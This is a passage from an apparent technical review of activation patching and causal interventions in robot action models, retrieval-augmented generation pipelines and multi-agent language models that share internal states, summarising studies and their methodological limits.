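In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) patched states from one task into another and used cosine similarity to see which task the resulting actions resembled more. Their main rate excludes steps where the two similarities are within 0.05 of each other. For the model X-VLA, this removes 60% of the steps, so the reported rate of 99.8% applies only to the remaining 40%. For GR00T N1.5, the patched-in task prevailed in 57.0% of cases when the researchers compared commands but in only 6.7% when they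 compared gripper velocity, so the conclusion about this model depends on which measure is used.

An action module can produce different movements for the same input because it starts from random noise. Researchers can reuse the same noise in every run, as they do with image generators. The study of the three models did this and repeated its patches inside the backbone with eight different noise draws, so that no result would depend on a single draw. Grant and colleagues reused the noise in their tests on a real robot but did not match it in simulation.

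### From one prediction to a whole episode

Reusing the noise makes one prediction repeatable, but a robot makes many predictions in a row, and each action chunk moves the arm and changes what the cameras show. If a patch changes the first movement, the original and patched runs receive different inputs from then on. Their states at the same moment no longer correspond, and later differences mix the patch's direct effect with the effect of the new images. Replaying a text agent from an altered step raises a similar problem.

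One solution is to patch only the first prediction of each episode, as the study of the three models did. At that point, the robot's starting position was the same in both runs and both objects were visible. Its band may therefore miss connections that matter for grasping or letting go. The researchers answer that the versions with fewer connections completed whole tasks. This supports using those versions, but they had been retrained, so it is weak evidence about how the original model controls a grasp. Wulff and Cangelosi used moments from throughout the recorded episodes but never let the robot act on a patched prediction, so they could not tell whether a small change in loss would be harmless or make the gripper miss.

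Grant and colleagues instead patched at every step of an episode:

H_t(B) ← H_t(A)

The researchers recorded the state H_t(A) at step t of a successful episode of task A and copied it into the action module while the robot was attempting task B. In π0.5, they replaced the states at layers 16 and 17 for all 50 positions of the action chunk. The robot completed task B in 2.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, and by the researchers' measure its actions followed task A in 99.6%. On a real arm, it performed task A in all 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. Patches in a random direction almost never had this effect.

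Grant and colleagues then moved the object by 10–15 cm. The patched arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on air, or on another block if one was there. They conclude that the model represents a task as a movement to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such models fail when someone moves an object slightly.

The wiring could explain this more simply. The action module of π0.5 has 18 layers, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two if the numbering starts at 0. Replacing every action position there leaves almost no path around the patch, so the output has to be close to the recorded movement whatever the camera shows. The arm would return to the old coordinates even if the model had originally found them by looking at the object. Without a patch, the arm did go to the object's new position, so the model can use the current picture at least over that distance. The random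 patches show that the recorded content matters, but that would be true of any recorded movement.

Patches further upstream are more informative because the action module still has to compute the movement. When Grant and colleagues deleted the instruction, π0.5's success on one set of tasks fell from 90% to 6%. Copying in backbone states from episodes with the instruction raised it to 80%. Those states also included the recorded pictures, so replay could again explain part of the recovery. A narrower test changed only the backbone states at the instruction's positions and left the current pictures in place. In four of five models, this let the robot choose the right goal without an instruction, but random changes and changes taken from the wrong task did not.

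## Retrieval-augmented generation: a search step and a reader

In speech and robot models, one module passes vectors to the next, so a small change in the first usually makes a small change in what the second receives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the first module instead passes a short ranked list of texts. This module, the retriever, searches a collection for documents, and a language model, the reader, answers a question with those documents in its prompt.

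A typical pipeline has three steps.

1. The retriever turns the question into a vector q. It has already turned every document i in the collection into a vector d_i.
2. It gives each document a score, usually the dot product s_i = q · d_i, and ranks the documents by score.
3. The pipeline places the k highest-ranked documents in the reader's prompt along with the question, and the reader writes an answer.

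This retriever is a bi-encoder, meaning it processes the question and the document separately. A cross-encoder processes them together, which takes longer, so developers mostly use it to re-rank a short list.

The reader can answer without using the retrieved documents, because it receives the question directly and may have learned the answer in training. A study of the reader therefore has to separate the effect of stored knowledge from that of retrieved text.

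### Stored and retrieved answers in Atlas

If the document and the reader's weights both supply "Stockholm", a correct answer doesn't show which one the reader used. Farahani and Johansson (2024) made the two disagree in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*. They studied Atlas, whose reader has an encoder for the question and document and a decoder that writes the answer. They patched only the reader and gave it one-sentence documents built from templates, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]". They tested about 1,250 questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without the document.

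In every experiment, they measured how far the output leaned towards a false answer:

Y = log [P(false answer) / P(true answer)]

In the first experiment, the clean run used a document with the true answer, and the altered run replaced that answer with a false one of the same type, such as "Rome" for "Tehran". Copying states from the altered run into the clean run, a form of noising, shows where the reader carries an answer taken from the document. In the second experiment, all documents contained the false answer. The researchers added noise to the words for the subject or the relation, then restored clean states. This denoising tests what makes Atlas treat a document as relevant.

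One example is the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" When the document said that Milan was the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. When it said that Milan was the capital of Italy, Atlas answered "Stockholm" (0.64). But Atlas also answered "Milan" (0.98) when the document only described Milan as well known in Sweden, so it can copy from a text that doesn't answer the question.

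Farahani and Johansson report two effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The first compares the total effect in cases where Atlas switched to the false answer with cases where it kept the true one (d = 0.985). This is weak evidence that Atlas favors the document, because the total effect is calculated from the probabilities of the same two answers that define the groups. Better evidence is that the total effects over all cases looked much like those in the group that switched. The second compares the effects of adding noise to the subject and to the relation. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (d = −0.069), so subject and relation words mattered about equally on average.

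The indirect effects appear only as colour maps. In the first experiment, nearly all of the effect was at the tokens of the answer in the document, and MLP blocks in the middle layers had more effect than attention. The two documents differed only at those tokens, so the effect in the early layers almost had to be there. The more informative result is that the effect did not move to other tokens in later layers. One likely reason is that the decoder can attend to every position of the encoder's output, so the encoder does not have to move the answer elsewhere.

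In the second experiment, the subject and relation tokens had most of the effect in early layers, and the answer's tokens mattered more in later layers. Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas first checks whether the document is relevant and then extracts the answer. They found similar patterns with documents from Atlas's own retriever, keeping only those that mentioned one subject and one answer.

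These findings cover only questions that Atlas could already answer without retrieval, whereas people mostly use retrieval for questions the reader can't answer alone. Atlas was also trained together with its retriever, and Farahani and Johansson warn that an ordinary language model given documents may behave differently.

### Interventions and attributions in later readers

In *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied such ordinary models from the LLaMA and Qwen families. They added up attention weights between the answer in the passage, the rest of the passage, the question and the end of the prompt. Using these sums and a gradient-based check, they divided the reader's work into four stages, in the last of which stored and retrieved answers compete. This part of the study provides only attribution,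 because a large attention weight does not show that the output depends on it.

They also ran two interventions, one of which cut the attention between the question and the answer in the passage, one stage at a time. The direction of the result is unclear because their formula measures a drop in the probability of the passage's answer, their text describes an increase, and the figure caption refers to the stored answer instead.

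The other test switched off individual neurons. For each neuron, the researchers compared how often it was active with a passage and without one, and rescaled the two frequencies to add up to 1. They then computed

KAPE = −(p_int log p_int + p_ext log p_ext)

Here p_int is the share for prompts without a passage, and p_ext is the share for prompts with one. A low value means the neuron is active mainly in one of the two conditions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over three sets of questions. Without a passage, the model scored 32.66%.

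| Passage | No change | "Internal" neurons off | "External" neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains the answer | 55.96 | 49.39 | 43.32 |
| noisy | 16.75 | 13.31 | 18.05 |

Switching off the external neurons did more harm when the passage was good and helped slightly when it was noisy, as expected if they support the use of passages. But the model still did much better with a good passage than with none, so it can also use passages without these neurons. Switching off the internal neurons also hurt performance when the passage contained the answer. Since the comparison didn't include switching off random neurons, part of both drops may come from general damage to the model. The selection method could also pick out neurons that respond to a long prompt rather than to the knowledge in it.

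*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from LLaMA-3 8B on each of three question sets. For each answer, it builds an attribution graph, a map of how much each token's state contributes to later states and to the output. The graphs for correct answers have longer paths and more evenly spread contributions. The method holds the attention weights at their recorded values, so the graphs can show what the reader did with a passage after attending to it, but not why it attended to that passage rather than another.

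The intervention changed the attention weights directly. In early layers, it multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In later layers, it multiplied the weights between the question and the generated text by 1.5. On 667 questions with a mixture of useful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports the idea that the balance between question and passage matters, but the intervention made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

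*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes *LatDefuse*, a method that also intervenes. When a distracting passage misleads the reader, LatDefuse adjusts the reader's internal features until the known correct token becomes more likely. As with the repairs to Whisper, success doesn't show that those features caused the error. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) varies the relevance of the documents and compares the resulting states without patching them. It improves on the Atlas selection by including questions that the reader can't answer without retrieved documents.

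### Patching a retriever

The effect of patching a retriever is measured on a score rather than an answer. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) patched TAS-B, a bi-encoder with six layers of 12 attention heads that represents a document by the final state of a special first token. They looked for the states that carry term frequency, the number of times a query word occurs in the document. All else being equal, more occurrences should raise the score.

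Their experiment had four steps.

1. They took a query such as "average snowfall nyc" and chose one of its words, "snowfall".
2. They made two versions of each document, one with "snowfall" added at the end and one with a filler such as "a". The filler kept the two versions the same length.
3. They ran TAS-B on both versions, then copied states from the version with "snowfall" into the run on the other.
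4. They calculated recovery with the usual formula, using the document's score as the output.

They did this for the top 100 documents of each of 100 queries, which were the ones out of about 6,800 where adding the word changed scores the most. In early layers, the effect was at the added word and at earlier occurrences of the same word. By the last two layers, it had moved to the special first token.

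Four heads stood out: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 (layer, then head). Patching all four at once recovered slightly more than the whole difference in score, and disabling them lowered the scores considerably. The two earlier heads mostly attended to other occurrences of the word, while the two later ones did not. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the first pair detects repetition and the second combines it with other signs of relevance.

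The four heads mattered for the most relevant tenth of the documents and hardly at all for the least relevant tenth. No heads stood out when the researchers removed a query word instead of adding one. They infer that the heads amplify an existing sign of relevance but can't create one.

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu repeated the experiment in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) and found the same four heads. But when they put the word at the start of the document, three of the four had the lowest effects of all heads. In Spanish and Chinese, the effect appeared at similar tokens to those in English, but no heads stood out. The finding about which tokens show the effect is therefore more robust than the finding about these four heads.

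*MechIR* (2025), which introduces software for patching retrieval models, reports that the effect of added query words was spread over many heads in a bi-encoder but concentrated in several heads in a cross-encoder. This result differs from Chen and colleagues', possibly because *MechIR* uses documents at all levels of relevance. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) uses path patching to trace how the components of a cross-encoder combine. It concludes that the model computes a version of BM25, a classic formula based on word counts, that also takes meaning into account.

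These experiments explain a document's score, but the reader only receives the documents at the top of the ranking. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured rankings in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They identified features that change when helpful text is added to a query, then added the corresponding vector to the retriever's state for the original query. They scored the rankings from 0 to 100, using the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document and counting only the top ten. On the MS MARCO questions, the score rose from 30.485 to 30.532 for one retriever and from 33.438 to 33.896 for another. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, also re-ranked results by fixing features at chosen values, but neither experiment included a reader.

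### The threshold between retriever and reader

Multiplying a site's effect on the score by the score's effect on the answer does not give the site's effect on the answer, because the score affects the answer only through the choice of documents.

Suppose the pipeline passes only the highest-scoring document to the reader. In the corrupted run, the right document scores 0.50 and a rival scores 0.58. Two sites in the retriever, A and B, each add 0.05 to the right document's score when restored. The reader answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it gets the right document and 0.1 if it gets the rival.

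| Restored sites | Score of right document | Score of rival | Document passed on | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.58 | rival | 0.1 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.58 | rival | 0.1 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.58 | rival | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.58 | right | 0.9 |

Restoring either site alone has an effect of zero, but restoring both has an effect of 0.8, all of it due to interaction. The interaction comes from the selection step, because inside the retriever the two sites' contributions to the score just add up.

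Noising gives the opposite result, as it does whenever an outcome requires two sites to both be right. If the clean run is the last row of the table, corrupting either site lowers the score to 0.55 and the reader gets the rival, so each site has the full effect of 0.8.

Methods that need a gradient fail too. A tiny change in a document's score leaves the reader's prompt unchanged unless it reorders the documents, so the gradient of the answer with respect to the score is zero, except at an exact tie, where it is undefined. Attribution patching would therefore estimate an effect of zero for every site in the retriever, and Yan and colleagues' joint search would fail for the same reason. An agent's choice of which tool to call creates the same problem.

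The kind of patch also matters. A patch to one document's encoding, as in Chen and colleagues' study, changes one score. A patch to the query's encoding changes every score at once. What counts is then the margin between the right document (vector d₁) and the rival (d₂),

margin = q · (d₁ − d₂)

and a patch that raises both scores equally will not change the selection. When the pipeline passes on k documents, the threshold lies between ranks k and k + 1, although a change of order within the top k can also affect the reader.

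Averaging over many questions smooths the step. If a patch raises the margin by δ in every case, the average effect on the answer is

0.8 × (share of questions where the rival leads by less than δ)

This average rises gradually with δ, but it depends on both what the site contributes and how many questions are close calls. The same site could therefore look important on one set of questions and irrelevant on another.

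### A different document changes the reader's positions

Once a patch changes the retrieved document, the assumption that token positions align between runs fails in the reader. Suppose the right document has 140 tokens, the rival has 95, and the question comes after the document. Every token of the question is then 45 positions earlier in the run with the rival document. Even if both documents had 140 tokens, the 30th might be part of a city's name in one and a comma in the other. Copying the state at that position between runs would replace one token's state with that of an unrelated token.

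The question tokens and the last token of the prompt still have counterparts in the other run. Patching them can show from which layer onwards they carry the answer, as with the text tokens in vision-language models, but not which words of the document the answer came from.

The researcher also has to decide whether the retriever, the reader, or both receive the corrupted question. If both do, the reader's answer may change even when the documents stay the same. If only the retriever does, the corruption can affect the answer only through the documents.

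### What the workarounds give up

The most common solution is to hold the documents fixed, as the studies of readers do. All positions then match, and any change in the answer must come from the reader. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) also makes sure that one of its five documents contains the answer, so that a failure to find the answer can't distort the comparison. Because the retriever can't have an effect in this design, the design can show how a reader uses a bad passage but not why the pipeline supplied it.

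A second option is to patch the retriever and measure scores instead of ranks. In the worked example, sites A and B would each recover half of the 0.10 difference, which describes their contributions correctly. However, this measure also counts changes that don't affect the reader's input, such as a higher score for a document that is already first. Measuring the gap between a document's score and that of the last document selected would show how close a patch comes to changing the selection.

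A researcher could also replace the hard choice with a weighted one, in which document i has the weight

w_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

and the answer's probability is the weighted average over documents. With τ = 0.05 in the worked example, restoring A or B alone raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.15, and restoring both raises it by 0.34. The interaction shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.05. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), the original RAG model does weight its answers over several documents, so the method suits that model, at least for documents within the top k. For a pipeline with a hard choice, it analyses a different system, and the result depends on the chosen τ.

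Another workaround is to give the reader two documents of equal length and patch activations between the two runs. This works best when one document is an edited copy of the other, as with "Tehran" and "Rome", because the remaining words also match. Real search results rarely match this closely, so the experiment measures the reader's response to an edit the researcher chose rather than to the document that would have replaced the first.

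Padding can equalize lengths but may introduce differences of its own. To test how TAS-B represents document length, Savolainen and colleagues compared documents with irrelevant words added against documents with the same number of padding tokens. Adding a single word did not consistently lower the score, so they doubled the length of the documents. For reader models, *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* includes a useful control that compares one copy of the document containing the answer with five copies. The information is the same, so any difference comes from length and repetition.

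Copying the keys and values of all document tokens at once would avoid the need for equal lengths, as Staniszewski and colleagues showed for prompts in image generators. But it would treat the document as a single site, so it would give no detail about individual words.

### From the retriever to the answer

No known study copies an internal state of a retriever from one run to another and follows the effect to the reader's final answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier work usually explains one module alone. Its method compares the retriever's ranking with how much the reader uses each document, which is attribution rather than patching. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025) explains the retriever and the reader separately.

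The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked questions with both male and female answers, such as who is a famous athlete, and questions with a liberal and a conservative answer. The retriever passed one document to each of six readers. They changed the query's vector by scaling the part that lies along a direction p, the vector for the word "female" or "republican":

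q_α = q − cp + αcp, where c = (q · p) / ‖p‖²

As they raised α from 0 to 3, the retriever returned more documents about women, and the readers named more women. On the political questions, the answers of the two largest Llama models followed the documents, while those of the other readers levelled off near neutral. Kim and colleagues summarize such results with a linear model,

R = s · E + L + ε

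where R is the bias of the answers, E the bias of the retrieved documents, L the reader's bias without documents, and ε an error term. The sensitivity s measures how strongly a change in the documents affects the answers.

This experiment intervenes on a retriever state and measures the effect on the answer, but it doesn't locate anything inside the retriever, because it changes only the finished query vector, along a direction the researchers chose. The results are also averages. Any single question still has a threshold, and the trend is smooth because different questions cross their thresholds at different values of α. The scaling also lowered the retriever's score on a standard test of search quality, from 0.526 to 0.419 or lower at the settings that removed gender bias from the answers, so less relevant documents may explain part of the change in the answers.

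The missing experiment would measure how a retriever site affects the final answer. A researcher could patch the retriever, leave the reader's copy of the question intact, and run the reader from the start on the documents the retriever selects. This would not require a gradient or aligned positions, though the trace could not continue token by token through the reader. The reader would have to run only once for each distinct list of documents, which means two runs in the worked example, however many sites the researcher patches. Single patches often leave the list unchanged, so the researcher would also need to patch sites in groups.

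## Language models that pass internal states to each other

A retriever passes text to its reader, so its internal states cannot enter the reader. In some systems that combine several language models, however, one model (the sender) passes its internal states directly to the next (the receiver). Developers do this to save the time it takes to write and reread a message, and to keep information that the message would leave out.

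Passing internal states from one model to another is itself a patch, because states from one run enter another. But this is part of the system's normal operation, so observing it does not show whether the content of those states matters. To test that, a researcher has to replace them with states from a third run.

### Replacing one state

The simplest version comes from Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. The receiver runs up to layer j and the sender up to layer k, each on its own prompt. The sender's state at its last token then replaces the receiver's state at its last token:

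h_receiver(last, j) ← h_sender(last, k)

In one test, the sender read which landmark a person was visiting, and the receiver had to name the country without seeing that sentence. Passing the sender's internal state to the receiver is a form of denoising, with the receiver's uninformed run as the corrupted run. When both were copies of the same model, the receiver did almost as well as a single model that had read both prompts. Ramesh and Li also tried all 900 pairings of a sender layer with a receiver layer, using layers 1 to 30 of each, which resembles a causal trace with accuracy as the output measure.

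Adding or averaging the two states worked less well than replacing one with the other. Ramesh and Li suspect that these mixtures fall outside the receiver's normal range, since a sum has about twice the norm of a typical state.

### Joining two caches

Other systems pass on the sender's key-value cache, which contains much more than one vector. A transformer generating text uses this cache to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A receiver that has the sender's cache can attend to the sender's tokens as if it had processed them itself.

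Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS on this principle. In its sequential form, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three write no text. Each feeds its last-layer state back in as its next input for up to 80 steps, and Zou and colleagues call the resulting states latent thoughts. The next agent then places the previous agent's cache in front of its own at every layer l:

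K(l) = [K_sender(l); K_receiver(l)]

V(l) = [V_sender(l); V_receiver(l)]

The semicolon means that one list of vectors follows the other. The two lists can have different lengths, so no token in one run needs a counterpart in the other.

Positions may need correcting, because many models rotate each key by an angle proportional to its token's position. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) put the receiver's instructions first and the sender's cache after them. If the instructions have n tokens, the sender's token t has to move to position t + n, so they rotate its key further:

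R(t) k → R(t + n) k

Here k is the key before rotation and R(t) is the rotation for position t. If 50 tokens of instructions come first, the sender's first token moves from position 1 to position 51. Without this step, two tokens would have the same position.

Even after renumbering, the cache differs from what the receiver would have computed from text, because the sender produced its states without seeing the receiver's instructions. If the receiver had read the same words after those instructions, its states for the words would have depended on the instructions as well as the words. Jin and colleagues therefore assume only that the cache and the text have approximately the same effect.

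Their comparison suggests that the approximation can be poor. They gave Qwen3-8B a correct solution to a school maths problem, mixed with sentences from unrelated solutions, and asked it to continue. With 25 unrelated sentences mixed in, accuracy was 40% when the solution arrived as text and 77% when it arrived as a cache. Two nearly equivalent messages should not produce such different results, so either the approximation fails for long, noisy messages or the two conditions differed in some other way.

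Most of these systems use the same model as sender and receiver, because a key is useful only to queries from the layer and weights it was trained with. Jin and colleagues restrict their experiments to identical models for this reason, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) builds all four of its agents from one model. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) is an exception. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), it uses a small trained network to blend the two models' caches.

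### Better accuracy is not evidence of communication

Zou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 14.6% for LatentMAS. They also prove that an agent produces the same output from a relayed cache as it would from reading the earlier agent's output directly. The proof concerns what the cache preserves, but the receiver may still not use that information. Accuracy could also rise because any well-formed cache makes the receiver follow the answer format, or because the extra steps add computation.

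A control with mismatched content can separate these explanations. Let A be the receiver's accuracy with the cache for its own question, with the cache for another question, or with no cache. Then

A(own) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(own) − A(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any cache, and the second is the effect of receiving the right one. Only the second is evidence that the receiver used what the sender computed about the question.

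### An audit with substituted caches

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, applied this control to three released systems. They changed only the relayed cache and left the receiver and its prompt as they were. The substitutes were:

- a mismatched cache, which belonged to another question in the same batch of 20
- a zero cache of the same size
- a random cache, with the same mean and variance as the real one in each layer
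- a neutral cache, which the sender produced from a text of the same form that did not contain the answer

Zero and random caches, like Gaussian noise, may put the receiver into abnormal states. The mismatched caches are the same caches used in the unaltered condition, in a different order, so abnormal states can't explain a difference between those two conditions.

The first task gave the sender information that the receiver could not get elsewhere. The sender saw four invented pairs of names and words, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to pick which of four names went with a given word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in LatentMAS, averaged over three runs of 500 questions. In the last column, the receiver had the pairs in its own prompt as text.

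| Model | Own cache | Neutral | Mismatched | Zero | Pairs as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 22.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| phi-4 | 99.9 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The receiver clearly used the cache's content. Its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing with a neutral cache, and usually lower with a mismatched one. In Qwen3-8B, about 64% of the answers under a mismatched cache were correct for the other question. A mismatched cache can therefore steer the receiver toward wrong answers, so using it as the baseline overstates how much the right cache helps. The neutral cache is a fairer baseline, and compared with it, the right cache raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 76 percentage points.

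The text condition checks that the receiver can do the task at all. Cheng and colleagues do not use it to compare text with caches, because it also changes the receiver's prompt. They make a similar point about an experiment by Zou and colleagues, in which accuracy fell when decoded text replaced the relayed cache. That text was cut to its last 128 tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 85.5% with the shortened text and 92.3% for a version of the system that used full text throughout.

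The result also does not show that latent thoughts carried the pairs. The relayed cache includes keys and values for the sender's prompt, which contained the pairs, so the receiver could attend to them there. When Cheng and colleagues passed on only the latent thoughts, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with either the right or the mismatched cache. Most answers were also unreadable, so this setting may have stopped the receiver from working properly.

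### When the receiver has the question too

The second group of tasks consisted of standard benchmarks: GSM8K, science questions from ARC-Challenge and medical exam questions from MedQA. Here the receiver sees the whole question, so it can answer without using the message.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that the content had little or no effect. A non-significant difference is not enough to show this, because a small experiment can miss a large effect, so they used two one-sided tests on the difference τ = A(own) − A(other). One test has to reject τ ≤ −2.8 percentage points and the other τ ≥ 2.8. At the 5% level, both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for τ lies entirely between those limits. The margin of 2.8 is the average gain that Zou and colleagues claim over a text-based version of their system. Cheng and colleagues fixed the margin before seeing any results, and used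 a stricter significance threshold to allow for testing several tasks per model.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs of 500 questions. The researchers ran the receiver without a cache in only five of the nine cases.

| Model and task | Own | Mismatched | Zero | No cache | 90% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.76 | 89.24 | 92.00 | 92.36 | 1.08 to 1.96 |
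| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 88.28 | 88.08 | 95.76 | 95.64 | −1.19 to 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.68 | 93.68 | 92.96 | 93.04 | −0.98 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC | 96.60 | 96.96 | 96.24 | 96.64 | −1.08 to 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.20 | 74.80 | 60.52 | 64.20 | −1.34 to 2.14 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.56 | 94.00 | 93.16 | – | −1.06 to 0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC | 96.40 | 96.44 | 96.48 | – | −0.66 to 0.58 |
| Nemo-12B, GSM8K | 79.20 | 80.32 | 1.08 | – | −2.55 to 0.31 |
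| Nemo-12B, ARC | 13.44 | 14.32 | 0.32 | – | −2.74 to 0.98 |

All seven Qwen3 cases passed. The two Mistral-Nemo cases did not pass the stricter threshold, although their intervals also lie within the margin. Random caches reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every case, so the substitution reached the receiver.

The MedQA results show why the control is necessary. The relay raised accuracy by 11.0 points over no cache, but a cache from an unrelated medical question raised it by 10.6, so the content accounted for only 0.4 points. Part of the general benefit came from better formatting, since 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable without a cache, compared with 34 with the right one. In Qwen3-4B, the relay lowered the receiver's accuracy on both tasks, by 7.4 points on ARC.

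The margin is wide compared with the gains that Zou and colleagues report for these seven Qwen3 cases, which range from −1.6 to 2.3 points, but all seven intervals would also fit within ±2.3. A more important limitation is that the intervals don't cover variation between questions, because the five runs used the same 500 questions and differed only in the receiver's random choice of words. The GSM8K and ARC questions also came from the benchmarks' training sets, which the models may have memorized. On 500 GSM8K test questions, Qwen3-8B gave a similar τ of −0.64.

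Like any noising result, this shows only that the receiver does not need the content when it has the question. When the sender knew something the receiver did not, the relay helped because of its content.

### Two other systems under the same test

A relay may fail to deliver information that the receiver needs. Cheng and colleagues repeated the task with invented pairs on KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache (11 of 36 here), and on C2C, with Qwen2.5-7B as the sender. The receiver in all three systems was Qwen3-8B.

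| System | Own cache | Neutral | Mismatched | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

KVComm transferred a little of the content, while C2C transferred none that the experiment could detect. A second version of the experiment, with the pairs embedded in prose, gave the same result. If Cheng and colleagues had compared C2C only with a zero cache, they would have found a 17-point effect and might have mistaken it for communication. Their findings don't refute C2C's main published results, because they tested only one released configuration of each system and those results use a much smaller receiver.

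Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee a working relay either. In Llama-3.2-3B, LatentMAS shrank the states it fed back by a factor of about 83, and all 100 test outputs degenerated into repeated fragments. Generation worked with the cache alone but broke after a single step of latent thought.

### A second audit

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, independently tested LatentMAS with the same kind of mismatched message. They used fewer questions but included MATH-500, a set of competition problems that leaves more room for improvement. The table gives their results in percentage points. The last column shows the content effect that Cheng and colleagues found for the same model and benchmark.

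| Model and task | Questions × runs | Total effect | Any message | Content | Content, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 | – |
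| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 | – |

The audits agree best on Qwen3-4B and GSM8K. In both audits, receiving any message lowered accuracy and the right content recovered part of the loss, so a total near zero combined two opposite effects. The effect sizes in the second audit are uncertain because one answer in a set of 40 is worth 2.5 points. Zhang and Emu call an effect negligible if its interval lies within ±1 point. None of their intervals did, so they can't conclude that the content is useless in any of the cases they tested, while Cheng and colleagues can put an upper limit on its value for GSM8K and ARC. Content may still matter on harder problems, even when the receiver has the whole question, given the 6.67-point effect on MATH-500 (95% interval 0.42 to 12.50).

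Zhang and Emu add a control that the first audit lacks. They compare the sender's message with one that the receiver writes to itself using the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's message did 2 points worse than the receiver's own, with an interval that included zero. Content about the question helped in that test, but there was no sign that it had to come from another agent. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message did 10 points better, with an interval from 2.5 to 20.

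Both audits mostly swap whole messages, so they don't locate the content within the cache. In a narrower test, *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) changed one private fact behind a message between two copies of Qwen3-4B, which moved the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 points. Zhang and Emu also describe how to start from a mismatched message, restore selected layers or positions from the right one, and calculate recovery with the usual formula. That would be a causal trace of the message itself, but they report results only for whole messages.

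### Why another network cannot read the vector

Suppose a network multiplies its state h by a weight matrix W. A second network could hold Rh instead, for any invertible matrix R, and use the weights WR⁻¹. The result would be the same:

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

Training optimizes a network's output, so two networks needn't end up with the same internal coordinates. The seventh entry of a state may help represent a city in one network and verb tense in the other. The states may also differ in length, in which case they can't be swapped without a conversion.

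A researcher can try to learn the conversion by running both models on the same texts and recording pairs of states, a from the first and b from the second. The mapping is the matrix M and vector c that minimize

Σ ‖Ma + c − b‖²

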